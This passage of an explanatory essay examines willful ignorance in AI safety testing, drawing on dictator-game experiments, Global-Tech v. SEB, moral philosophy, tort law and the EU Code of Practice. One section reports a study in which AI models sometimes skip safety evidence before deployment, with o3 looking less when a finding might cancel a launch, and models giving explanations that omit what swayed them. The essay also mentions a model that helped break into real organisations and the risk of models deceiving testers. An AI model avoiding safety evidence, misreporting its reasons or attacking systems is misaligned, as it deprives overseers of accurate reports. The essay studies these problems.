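The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button, but only 56% did so, according to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*. When interests conflicted, the share choosing the fair option fell to 37%. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, report that of these dictators, all who had not looked took the $6, while three-quarters of those who had looked chose the fair option.

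Moral wiggle room is the freedom to act selfishly that people gain when the link between their action and its result is uncertain. A dictator who doesn't know that the partner will lose can take the extra dollar and still seem decent. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people choose fairly in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

A dictator who hasn't looked does no expected harm by taking the $6, because the partner gets $3 on average from either option. The selfish act, if there is one, is declining to look. This also makes the results harder to interpret. A dictator who simply overlooked the button would take the $6 too, so that choice doesn't show why someone didn't look.

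Larson and Capra tested whether having to click had put people off looking. Their dictators had to open either a folder that revealed the partner's payments or one that didn't, so looking took no more effort than not looking. Even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. About half (53%) still chose not to know, and the share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. Those last two percentages each come from only about nine dictators, so the study is weak evidence by itself.

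### Excuse-seeking, selfishness and inattention

Later studies confirmed that people often decline such information. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. The option to avoid it reduced the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that the data came from 22 studies and that this share fell from 55% to 39%.

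The team compared people who had asked for the information with people who had received it automatically, to separate excuse-seeking from inattention. Those who had asked were seven percentage points more likely to choose the altruistic option. If inattention were the only reason people stayed ignorant, the two groups would have chosen alike. The team infers that people who want to do right tend to look, and that people who want an excuse benefit from avoiding the information.

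The comparison shows that inattention can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that people avoid the information to have an excuse. A selfish dictator who will take the $6 regardless has no use for the information. If such people don't look, those who do will be more altruistic on average, even if nobody wants an excuse. A mix of selfish people who don't care and fair-minded people who don't pay attention could produce both of the team's main results.

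The self-image account, which Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele developed into a model in 2017, explains why people might value an excuse. People care what their choices imply about their own character, even when nobody is watching. Taking $6 with full knowledge is clear evidence of selfishness, but taking it without looking leaves room for doubt. According to *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), Grossman and van der Weele found that people who are neither firmly generous nor firmly selfish are the most likely to take the money without looking.

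Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, devised a more direct test, which kept the game the same but paid the dictator's share to another participant. A dictator who gains nothing needs no excuse for selfishness, so any remaining avoidance must have another cause. Across four studies, 62% to 72% of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 41% to 55% did so when it was not. On this evidence, concern about image explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. The usual method, which compares the rate of avoidance with the rate of open selfishness, would have put that share above half.

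The way the experimenters posed the question also had a large effect. In a version with no conflict between the two players' payments, 47% of participants avoided the information when they could choose an option right away, compared with 25% when they first had to say whether they wanted to know. That points to laziness, confusion or inattention, though Larson and Capra's dictators also had to make an explicit choice, and about half of them declined the information.

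Tho Pesch and colleagues had 878 online participants play several versions of the game, with charities receiving the other payments. About 23% ignored the information when their own money was at stake, 20% when they were dividing money between two charities, and 13% when one option was simply better. Some people may avoid information because they dislike making a trade-off, even when their own money is not at stake.

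Because the same people played each version, the researchers could also look for individual patterns. When the person's own money was at stake, about 21% of the decisions to ignore the information came from people who ignored it only in that version and who had been fair when everything was visible. This is the pattern expected from someone seeking an excuse. Exley and Kessler's method gives only 9% on the same data, partly because it subtracts one group average from another, so people who ignored the information only in the charity version cancel out some of the apparent excuse-seekers. The lower overall rates may reflect the repeated design, since participants ignored the information less in later rounds and the less generous ones were more likely to drop out.

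Not every experiment has reproduced the original effect. In one by Lind and colleagues, 78% of dictators looked at their partner's payments, and selfish choices did not rise significantly when those payments were hidden. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* reports a null result for bribery and points out that people may need less of an excuse where taking bribes isn't a serious breach of a norm. By contrast, *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* found that about two-thirds of participants avoided the information, and that selfish choices rose by around 21 points when players didn't know each other's politics. The effect is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the setting.

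### What carries over to a company

Companies decide in groups, but a few results suggest that deciding together doesn't remove the problem. In another version of the original experiment, two dictators chose together, and the partner lost out only if both chose selfishly. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports that each dictator was much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone. A manager who can assume that a colleague would have objected is in a similar position.

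*Expressive voting versus information avoidance* compared people who decided alone with people who voted, in an experiment about climate change. In every arrangement, selfish choices were more common when information was hidden, most noticeably among individuals and in one of the voting groups. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people find it much easier to hold a biased belief when all their peers share it. That could apply to a safety team whose members all expect a model to pass a dangerous-capability evaluation.

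These experiments are very different from a company's decision about whether to test a product. Larson and Capra, Exley and Kessler, and tho Pesch and colleagues studied students and online workers. According to Big Think, most people in the pooled studies came from Europe and the United States, and each task was a one-off.

Developers also have different reasons for avoidance than players in the game. A company has no self-image to protect, although its managers do, and it would have commercial and legal reasons to avoid a result even if nobody felt guilty. A dictator who looks can still take the $6, but a developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a release. The game therefore leaves out what is probably the developer's strongest reason not to look. It also leaves out some restraints, such as employees who might object and critics who might notice a missing test.

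A developer's information also isn't free and certain, so a developer can look without learning much. *Partial ignorance*, a review, proposes that people who can't avoid inconvenient information altogether limit their exposure to it, seek out contrary information or interpret it in their own favour. A developer that ran a short test and read the results leniently would resemble these people more than it would resemble the dictator who never clicks to reveal the information.

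The finding about explicit choices may be the most useful one for a developer's safety framework. If a named person had to record a decision to run or skip each test, fewer tests might be missed through neglect. A developer deliberately avoiding a result could still record a decision to skip the test, but would then find it harder to claim to have forgotten it.

### AI models that could inspect the evidence

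An AI model can face the same choice if a developer lets it decide which checks to make before a launch. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Omer Tafveez of the University of Michigan tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model played a professional, such as a clinical director about to launch an emergency triage system, and chose whether to inspect the safety evidence or deploy without looking at it. A model that inspected the evidence saw a finding and could then halt, proceed or make a partial fix.

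A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Tafveez combined five professional fields, three probabilities of a problem, four levels of severity, five inspection costs and three ways of presenting the evidence into 900 scenarios. Each model went through every scenario five times.

When the prompt offered a named safety report, Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. The severity of past problems mattered most. For o3, the inspection rate rose from 15% when past problems had been negligible to 89% when they had been serious. The probability of a problem mattered much less. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points for any model.

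This is odd, because the models nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected gains and losses. Suppose that any hidden problem would make the launch fail and that a model would cancel if it found one. Inspecting then avoids a loss of 150 points whenever there is a problem, so it is worth 150*p* − *c* points, where *p* is the probability of a problem and *c* is the number of points deducted for looking. When *c* is 60, this comes to −45 if *p* is 10% and +45 if *p* is 70%, so a model that followed this calculation would never look at 10% and always look at 70%. The prompts don't say how often a problem leads to failure, so the models could reasonably have used other numbers, but one would still expect the probability to matter more than it did.

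After inspecting, the models mostly responded sensibly, halting in 88% to 100% of the cases where the finding called for it. Tafveez notes that Opus 4.8 inspected the most and halted the least, in 53% of the cases it inspected, and treats looking and caution as separate traits. A simpler explanation for the low figure is that Opus 4.8 inspected nearly all the scenarios, half of which called for a halt, whereas o3 looked mainly when the danger was serious and so had more reason to halt.

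### Separating the cost of looking from the cost of knowing

Tafveez used 50 more scenarios to test whether the models were avoiding the inspection itself or what they might learn from it. He varied whether the inspection was free or cost 60 points, and whether a model that found a problem had to fix it before launch. In some versions, he added a warning to the prompt that this duty might delay or cancel the project.

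| Share of runs in which the model inspected | Free, no duty | 60 points, no duty | Free, duty with possible cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |

When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the warning about delay or cancellation, o3's inspection rate recovered to 86% and Sonnet 4.6's to 96%. With the 60-point cost in place, adding a duty made two models look more often. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 33% to 55% with the warning and 47% without it, and Opus 4.8's rose from 72% to 96% with the warning and 92% without it. The duty may have made inspection seem like a normal part of the job.

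Tafveez concludes that the models showed little strategic ignorance, which means avoiding information because having it would create a cost, a duty or blame. The price of the inspection deterred them much more than the duty to fix a problem did. Another AI model classified their explanations for skipping the inspection and found none that presented ignorance as useful. Two people who checked a sample agreed with its classifications more than 90% of the time.

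This conclusion seems right for three of the models. It is less convincing for o3, which always looked when looking had no penalty and carried no duty, but looked only 40% of the time when a finding might cancel the launch. Tafveez attributes most of that fall to the threatened loss of points rather than to the duty itself. But losing the launch is also a disadvantage of knowing. Tafveez counts avoiding knowledge because it would cause delays as strategic ignorance, but only if the model openly stated that reason.

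A model might prefer not to know about a problem because of the payoffs. If the problem causes failure with probability *q*, launching anyway earns 100 − 250*q* points on average, which is positive when *q* is below 40%. A model that thinks *q* is below 40% will therefore expect to lose points if a finding forces it to cancel. A developer faces the same calculation when its commitment requires it to delay a profitable release.

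This doesn't show that o3 made the calculation. In the main experiment, o3 inspected more often when told that requesting the report would trigger a review that might cancel the project, so its response depended on the prompt's wording. The models' explanations can't establish whether o3 made the calculation either. In a follow-up on selected cases that a model had skipped, presenting scattered records as a possible report changed 48% to 80% of the decisions, but the models often didn't mention this change when explaining their decisions.

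The experiment has other limits. Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had inspected less in them, so the percentages don't estimate how often a model would look in general. The points had no value outside the prompt, and the models may have recognised the exercise as a test. The study is a single-author preprint covering models from only two companies. In each prompt, Tafveez told the model that evidence might be available, what it would give up by looking and how likely a problem was. A model preparing a real launch might have to notice that a check was missing, which this experiment didn't measure.

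## Responsibility for arranged ignorance: the case of Global-Tech v. SEB

A developer that promises safeguards only if it finds a model dangerous can keep that promise by making sure it never makes the finding. Courts have long had to judge people who deliberately avoid learning an inconvenient fact. The leading American case, Global-Tech v. SEB, concerned a patent on a deep fryer.

In the late 1980s, the French company SEB invented a fryer whose outer surface stays cool, and obtained a US patent for it in 1991. In 1997, the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell the copy without infringing a patent, but didn't tell him about the copying. The lawyer failed to find SEB's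 patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

SEB sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in 2011 as *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* A company that sells someone else's patented invention without permission infringes the patent even if it doesn't know the patent exists. But SEB also accused Pentalpha of inducing Sunbeam and other companies to infringe, and the Court held that inducement requires knowledge. Pentalpha said it had not known about the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew earlier.

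Eight of the nine justices ruled against Pentalpha anyway. They relied on willful blindness, the legal doctrine that treats deliberate avoidance of a strongly suspected fact as equivalent to knowing it. The doctrine requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court thought a jury could find both. Pentalpha had copied the fryer because it valued the technology, and the model it copied was made for sale overseas. Its chief executive, John Sham, a named inventor on many US patents, knew that such products usually carry no US patent markings. The most telling evidence was that Sham didn't tell the lawyer the fryer was a copy. The Court could imagine no motive for this except to prepare "a claim of plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information,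 Sham said only that patent searches aren't easy.

The justices wanted to distinguish willful blindness from recklessness and negligence, which are lesser kinds of fault. A reckless person knowingly takes a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court considered this test too weak because a known risk may be far from probable, and someone can be indifferent to it without doing anything to stay ignorant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before held that willful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

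Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness isn't knowledge and that judges shouldn't extend a statute to people who seem as culpable as those it covers. He also doubted that they always are as culpable. A defense lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying may be less culpable than one who knowingly presents the lie, and Kennedy suggested that blame might depend on a person's reasons for staying blind. He thought the doctrine was unnecessary too, since a jury can treat an effort to avoid evidence as a sign that the person already knew.

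### A test arranged to find nothing

Suppose a developer's own biologists have spent a few afternoons with a helpful-only version of a new model, which doesn't refuse requests, and think it could probably help a novice make a weapon. The developer hires an outside laboratory to test the model but gives it the public version, which refuses most of the questions. The developer doesn't tell the laboratory about the biologists' opinion or the helpful-only version. The laboratory reports that it found no dangerous ability.

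Like the patent lawyer's letter, that report is accurate but of little use. The developer appears to meet both of the Court's requirements, because it strongly suspected the truth and withheld what the laboratory needed to find it. Cost is a poor excuse, since the better version of the model already existed.

The doctrine would not apply if the facts were slightly different. If the biologists had merely been unable to rule out the danger, the developer would not have believed that the danger was highly probable. OpenAI promised to act on much less than such a belief, and it put ChatGPT agent under stronger safeguards without direct evidence that the model was dangerous. A developer that suspects a 30% chance of danger and releases the model unprotected may be reckless, but it is probably not willfully blind.

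If the developer had run no test, a court would have to decide whether doing nothing counts as a deliberate action. The Supreme Court faulted the lower court for not requiring active efforts to avoid knowledge, but it cited an appeals court that treats intentionally failing to investigate strong warning signs as deliberate action. The doctrine may therefore apply more readily to a developer that stages a test with no chance of finding the capability than to one that never tests.

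Sincere optimism leaves a larger gap. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft statute that the Court discussed, makes an exception for a person who actually believes that the suspected fact doesn't exist. Executives who have talked themselves into believing that a model is safe would not strongly suspect that it is dangerous, so motivated reasoning can protect them better than a calculated plan to avoid finding out.

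No public evidence about AI developers is as clear as Sham's silence. For example, OpenAI withheld its biology and chemistry thresholds from METR during the gpt-oss review, but METR knew this and said so publicly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Willful blindness counts as the knowledge that some other law requires. Patent law already prohibited Pentalpha's conduct if done knowingly. But breaking a voluntary safety framework is not itself an offense, so a critic who proved that a developer effectively knew about a dangerous capability might establish only that it broke a promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but if a framework's duties begin with a formal determination, proof of strong suspicion may still not trigger them.

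It also helped SEB that one man, Sham, knew nearly everything, including how overseas products were marked, and decided what to tell the lawyer. In an AI company, an engineer may see a worrying result, a manager may set the testing schedule for unrelated reasons, and an executive who has heard from neither may approve the release. Each can truthfully deny having both strongly suspected the danger and avoided confirming it.

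In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to combine several innocent states of mind into a guilty one, and with reason, since this could turn a failure of communication into a deliberate wrong. Adding up knowledge also doesn't help if nobody tested the model, because the employees would then have at most suspicions about what it can do.

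### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A developer that arranges its own ignorance may have done wrong even if the law has no remedy against it. The philosopher Holly Smith described the structure of such cases in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, a danger reported in a medical journal that he should have read but didn't. He is trying to help the baby, and he acts sensibly given what he believes. Smith calls his earlier failure to read the journal a "benighting act" because it leaves him unable to see that the later treatment is wrong.

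An AI developer might skip a test in January and release the model in March. If only people's state of mind in March matters, everyone involved has an excuse. On Smith's account, we should instead ask whether the people who skipped the test in January could foresee that doing so might lead them to release a dangerous model. They could hardly deny that the risk was foreseeable if their company had published a framework explaining it.

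It is harder to say how much developers who avoid a test are to blame for. Suppose two developers skip the same test for the same reason, and by luck one model turns out to be harmless while the other helps someone start an epidemic. One can hold that the developers are equally blameworthy, or that the second is also to blame for the deaths. On either view, the first developer did something wrong, even though its model caused no harm and it never broke its promise.

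In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen argues that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. That requires an earlier failure, such as not checking something. But they may have failed to check because they didn't realize they should, and then they must be to blame for that ignorance too. Tracing blame back this way ends only at a choice that someone made while believing it was wrong, all things considered. Rosen thinks such choices are so hard to identify, even in one's own case, that nobody can be confident about blaming anyone.

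This argument somewhat weakens easy accusations. An executive may know exactly what a skipped test might have found and still believe that skipping it was right, because a delay would have let a less careful competitor take the lead. Anthropic gave similar reasoning for dropping its promise to pause. If the executive is sincere, we can't trace his responsibility back to a choice he thought was wrong.

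William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that Rosen asks for too much. He argued that people are also responsible for ignorance that comes from laziness, overconfidence or a habit of dismissing unwelcome views, provided one could reasonably have expected them to do better. This holds even if they never knew they were doing wrong. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), Elizabeth Harman rejects Rosen's starting point when the mistake is a moral one. On her view, someone who sincerely thinks it acceptable to endanger strangers for market share has a bad moral belief, and that belief does not excuse them.

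Harman's reply doesn't cover a safety team that wrongly believed its test was good enough, because the team's mistake is one of fact. FitzPatrick's reply does, and it seems better, but it depends on what one can reasonably expect of testers in a young field. It would be unfair to blame a team for not using a method nobody had invented, but leaving out well-known techniques is harder to excuse.

People who are to blame for not knowing may still deserve less blame than people who knew. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch rejects the traditional legal claim that willful ignorance is always as bad as knowledge. He argues that a person who goes ahead despite a strong suspicion is already reckless, and that violating a duty to become reasonably informed adds to that person's blame. If the violation is serious enough, the person can be as blameworthy as someone who acted knowingly.

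On Sarch's account, the developer that hid its helpful-only model from the laboratory may be as culpable as one that knew, because it could easily have learned the truth and avoided doing so to escape a burden. Anthropic also went without information for a while when it halted its cyber evaluations in July 2026, but its tests had just broken into real organizations. That gave it a good reason to stop testing, so its ignorance adds little blame.

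### What a conditional promise asks for

In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So a promise to do Y if X happens is kept whenever X doesn't happen, whatever else the person does. This is usually harmless. For example, a developer that promises safeguards for dangerous capabilities doesn't break its promise by leaving them out of a model that has no such capabilities.

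If a safety commitment applies only when the developer finds that its model has a dangerous capability, rather than whenever the model has one, the developer can avoid the evaluations that would reveal the capability and so keep its promise without having to act.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the promise was for. Suppose a nurse tells a patient's family, "If his temperature goes above 39 degrees, I'll call the doctor," and then never takes his temperature. Even if she had said "if I find his temperature is above 39 degrees," the family could fairly accuse her of breaking her word. They were relying on her to check, because they had no thermometer and thought she was using hers.

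Some conditional promises don't oblige the person who made them to check whether the condition has been met. Someone who tells a friend, "If you ever need a place to stay, you can have my spare room," doesn't have to call every week to ask, because the friend will know about the need and can mention it. A duty to check seems to arise when the person who made the promise is much better placed to find out, and the people it protects are relying on that. Both are true of an unreleased AI model, which outsiders can test only if the developer lets them.

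Contract law has a similar idea. When a house purchase depends on the buyer getting a mortgage, American courts generally expect the buyer to make a reasonable effort to get one, so a buyer who has changed his mind can't get out of the purchase by never applying. Safety frameworks are mostly not contracts, so this rule is a guide to what fair dealing requires, not grounds for the public to sue. A developer can also disclaim the duty by saying plainly that it may not test, which would be honest, but its promise would then offer little reassurance.

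People often compare this kind of avoidance to crossing the street to avoid someone asking for money. Both the pedestrian and the developer want to avoid a situation where refusing looks bad, and laboratory experiments on avoiding information suggest that some of those who cross would have given if asked. But the pedestrian can already see that the person may need help, so he is mostly avoiding a request rather than information. He also leaves that person no worse off, and the next passer-by may give something. A developer that releases an untested model may create a danger that didn't exist before, and perhaps nobody else was in a position to discover it in time. The comparison would be closer if the pedestrian had promised his daughter that he would give to anyone who asked him that day.

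### Nobody can investigate everything

The list of things a model might do is endless, and a developer can't test for all of them. It can reasonably use this to defend not testing for remote or trivial dangers. The defense gets weaker as the developer's suspicion grows, as the possible harm increases, and as the test becomes easier to run.

Even a weak suspicion can justify a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model is dangerous. A test costs $5 million and catches a dangerous model half the time. If the test catches it, safeguards costing $200 million remove the danger. Without the safeguards, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion in damage.

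- expected damage prevented by testing: 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $10 billion = $10 million
- expected cost of testing and safeguards: $5 million + 0.02 × 0.5 × $200 million = $7 million

With these figures, the test is worth running if the model has at least a 1.25% chance of being harmful, and here the chance is 2%. Under *Global-Tech*, willful blindness requires belief in a high probability, so a developer can be wrong to skip the test even when the probability it sees is far too low for a court to call it willfully blind.

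The developer's reason for not looking isn't part of this calculation, but it affects how much blame the developer deserves and is evidence about the figures used. A developer that skips a test because it expects a bad result must think the danger is fairly likely, so it can't also claim that the danger was too remote to be worth checking.

### Negligence and the missing test

Negligence law comes closer to this way of thinking than willful blindness does, because a plaintiff need not prove that the defendant knew or strongly suspected anything. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain that AI developers in the United States, like everyone else, already owe reasonable care to people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm. In one of their examples, a company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating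 how people could misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to make a computer worm that he couldn't otherwise have made. They think the company would plausibly be liable to the worm's victims.

Some courts might decide that a developer couldn't have foreseen a crime committed with its model, or might protect the developer from liability for policy reasons, as some have protected gun manufacturers. But a developer whose own framework lists cyberattacks as a risk would have trouble claiming that one was unforeseeable.

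A court would also look at what other developers do. Failing to follow an industry's safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, but following common practice is not a complete defense. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for allowing only three days for testing, even if every other AI company did the same.

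A developer's promises may also count. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that companies' commitments to governments can help justify a legal duty. Governments obtained these commitments partly to protect the public, and may have held back from regulating because of them. He applies the argument to a duty to guard against releasing AI agents that commit fraud and similar wrongs. He acknowledges that it stretches the usual rule, which requires the victim to have personally relied on the promise. If courts accepted the argument, they could probably extend it to promises about dangerous-capability evaluations.

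Victims would still have to connect the missing test to their injury by showing that it would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have held the model back or protected it. A developer that never tested has also left them without the evidence to show this. Wagner found the same difficulty with toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful, because courts have often relaxed this requirement. For example, when a manufacturer gives no warning of a danger, some courts presume that the user would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further. It said that a jury may infer that negligence caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely.

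The first lawsuits over shortened tests concern mental health rather than weapons. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before a Google product. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A court ruling on this dispute could show how much testing the law requires.

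Negligence law can also discourage AI companies from testing, as it can chemical manufacturers, because a company's own studies may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan points out that the studies may even expose the company to punitive damages by proving that it knew of the risk. He doubts that strict liability would solve this problem for AI, although it does in Polinsky and Shavell's economic model. Proof of a company's knowledge would still raise the damages, and proof that its model caused the harm would cost the company even more than under negligence, because the victim would no longer have to show carelessness.

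Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make ignorance more expensive. A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover the harm, or had not employed competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable if it had not employed such investigators. These penalties would make it riskier to avoid finding out, but only for a developer that causes harm, gets sued and loses. They would also do little to prevent a disaster so large that the damages would bankrupt the company anyway. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate before anyone is hurt, and must give independent parties the power to check that they have done it properly.

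## The European Code of Practice and a legal duty to test well

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas a lawsuit over a missing safety test usually comes after someone has been hurt. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes when developers should run these evaluations and how good they should be.

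### A duty that starts with training compute

The Act's testing rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models and those that could do large-scale harm. Deciding whether a model belongs in this group could require the very evaluation that a developer might want to avoid, so the Act uses a presumption based on training compute. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

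A developer can work out this figure before it runs any safety test. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Under the original American chemical law, by contrast, the regulator often needed some evidence of danger before it could order a test.

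However, compute is a rough guide to danger. If the same developer stopped at 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^24 and the presumption wouldn't apply, although the two models would be nearly identical. A small model trained on dangerous biology could also be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on novels. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that a growing share of progress comes after the initial training, for instance from letting a model use more computing power to answer each question. The training total doesn't include that extra power.

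The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. But in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold, consider thresholds based on capabilities, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. A capability threshold would correspond more closely to the danger, but someone would again have to test a model to find out whether the duty to test applied.

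Under the Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and its guidance explains that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics (EY, 2025). The developer avoids the duty to test only if the Commission accepts this argument, whereas under a voluntary framework the developer usually makes that decision itself.

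### Who signed, and what signing means

Developers don't have to sign the Code. Those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so refusing to sign doesn't remove the duty to test. The Code is a stopgap until Europe publishes a formal technical standard, and developers that follow that standard would be legally presumed to comply.

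The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to passages from the Commission's website quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code is much more detailed than the Act, which covers model evaluation in a single sentence. But a company that rejects the Code still has to satisfy that sentence, with less guidance on what the Commission will accept.

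### Can a developer still skip or delay the test?

Under the Code, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and it may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Unlike several voluntary frameworks, the Code doesn't let a developer release a model without making a finding.

Calling a model experimental probably wouldn't help either. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first making it available there, and customers can use a preview just as they can use a finished product.

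The developer must also give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time of release. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if it has already sent an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and the office thinks it is acting in good faith. Google published its account of the dangerous-capability evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three months after launch. Under the Code, the office would have that account within about three weeks, but the public might still have to do without it, because signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was released before 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring such models into line, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

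Some duties continue after release. A developer must update its report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident or a much better method of evaluation. It must also generally send a new report on its most capable models every six months. If someone finds a better way to elicit a dangerous ability half a year after launch, the developer can't simply rely on its original score.

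The rules are weaker for models that only the developer's staff use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code calls for testing throughout a model's life, but until the full assessment is due, signatories can rely on "lighter-touch model evaluations" at points they choose. An unreleased model like the one that helped break into Hugging Face in July 2026 might have needed only these lighter evaluations. The Code mostly prevents signatories from skipping or delaying the test for a public release, but it gives them considerable room to do so for models used internally.

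### Can it still run a weak test?

The Code requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk of the model deceiving its testers. Their elicitation must at least match what a relevant attacker could manage, and they must give the model the kinds of tools it will have in normal use.

The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, going beyond "best practice", which is whatever developers accept as the best methods at the time. A company therefore can't defend weak testing by showing that its competitors test no better. The Code also gives fine-tuning as an example of how to elicit a model's abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI had answered criticism of its testing by pointing out that no standard required fine-tuning. Because the Code lists it only as an example, a developer could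 still argue that it wasn't needed in a particular case.

Testers must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The phrase "if it exists" leaves a small gap, since a developer could avoid making such a version. The developer would still have to give testers enough engineering support to find refusals that might artificially lower the scores.

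The Code is less firm about time, giving "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That is about four weeks, whereas testers reportedly had only a few days for OpenAI's o3. A shorter test isn't automatically a breach, but the developer would need a good reason for it. Testers must also have enough computing power and staff, as well as time to design the tests and analyse the results.

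The AI Office can check some of this from the Model Report, which must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with human scores for comparison where they apply
- how the developer elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers
- what access and resources the testers had
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

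The random samples are an easy way to expose a bad test. If the model refused half the questions, five samples would include at least one refusal about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). They are less useful for rarer faults. If a broken tool spoiled one attempt in ten, five samples would include a spoiled attempt only about 41% of the time, though the office can ask for more samples.

The Code therefore rules out weak tests, but its effect depends on whether officials can recognise them. That can be difficult, because "state of the art" is a matter of judgement and developers usually know more about their own models than officials do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the Code's standard. It notes practices such as flexible computing limits in some cyber tests and scoring that allowed five attempts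 in some weapons tests. Such details show that a tester tried more than the simplest method, but better methods might still have found more.

### When outsiders must test, and when they needn't

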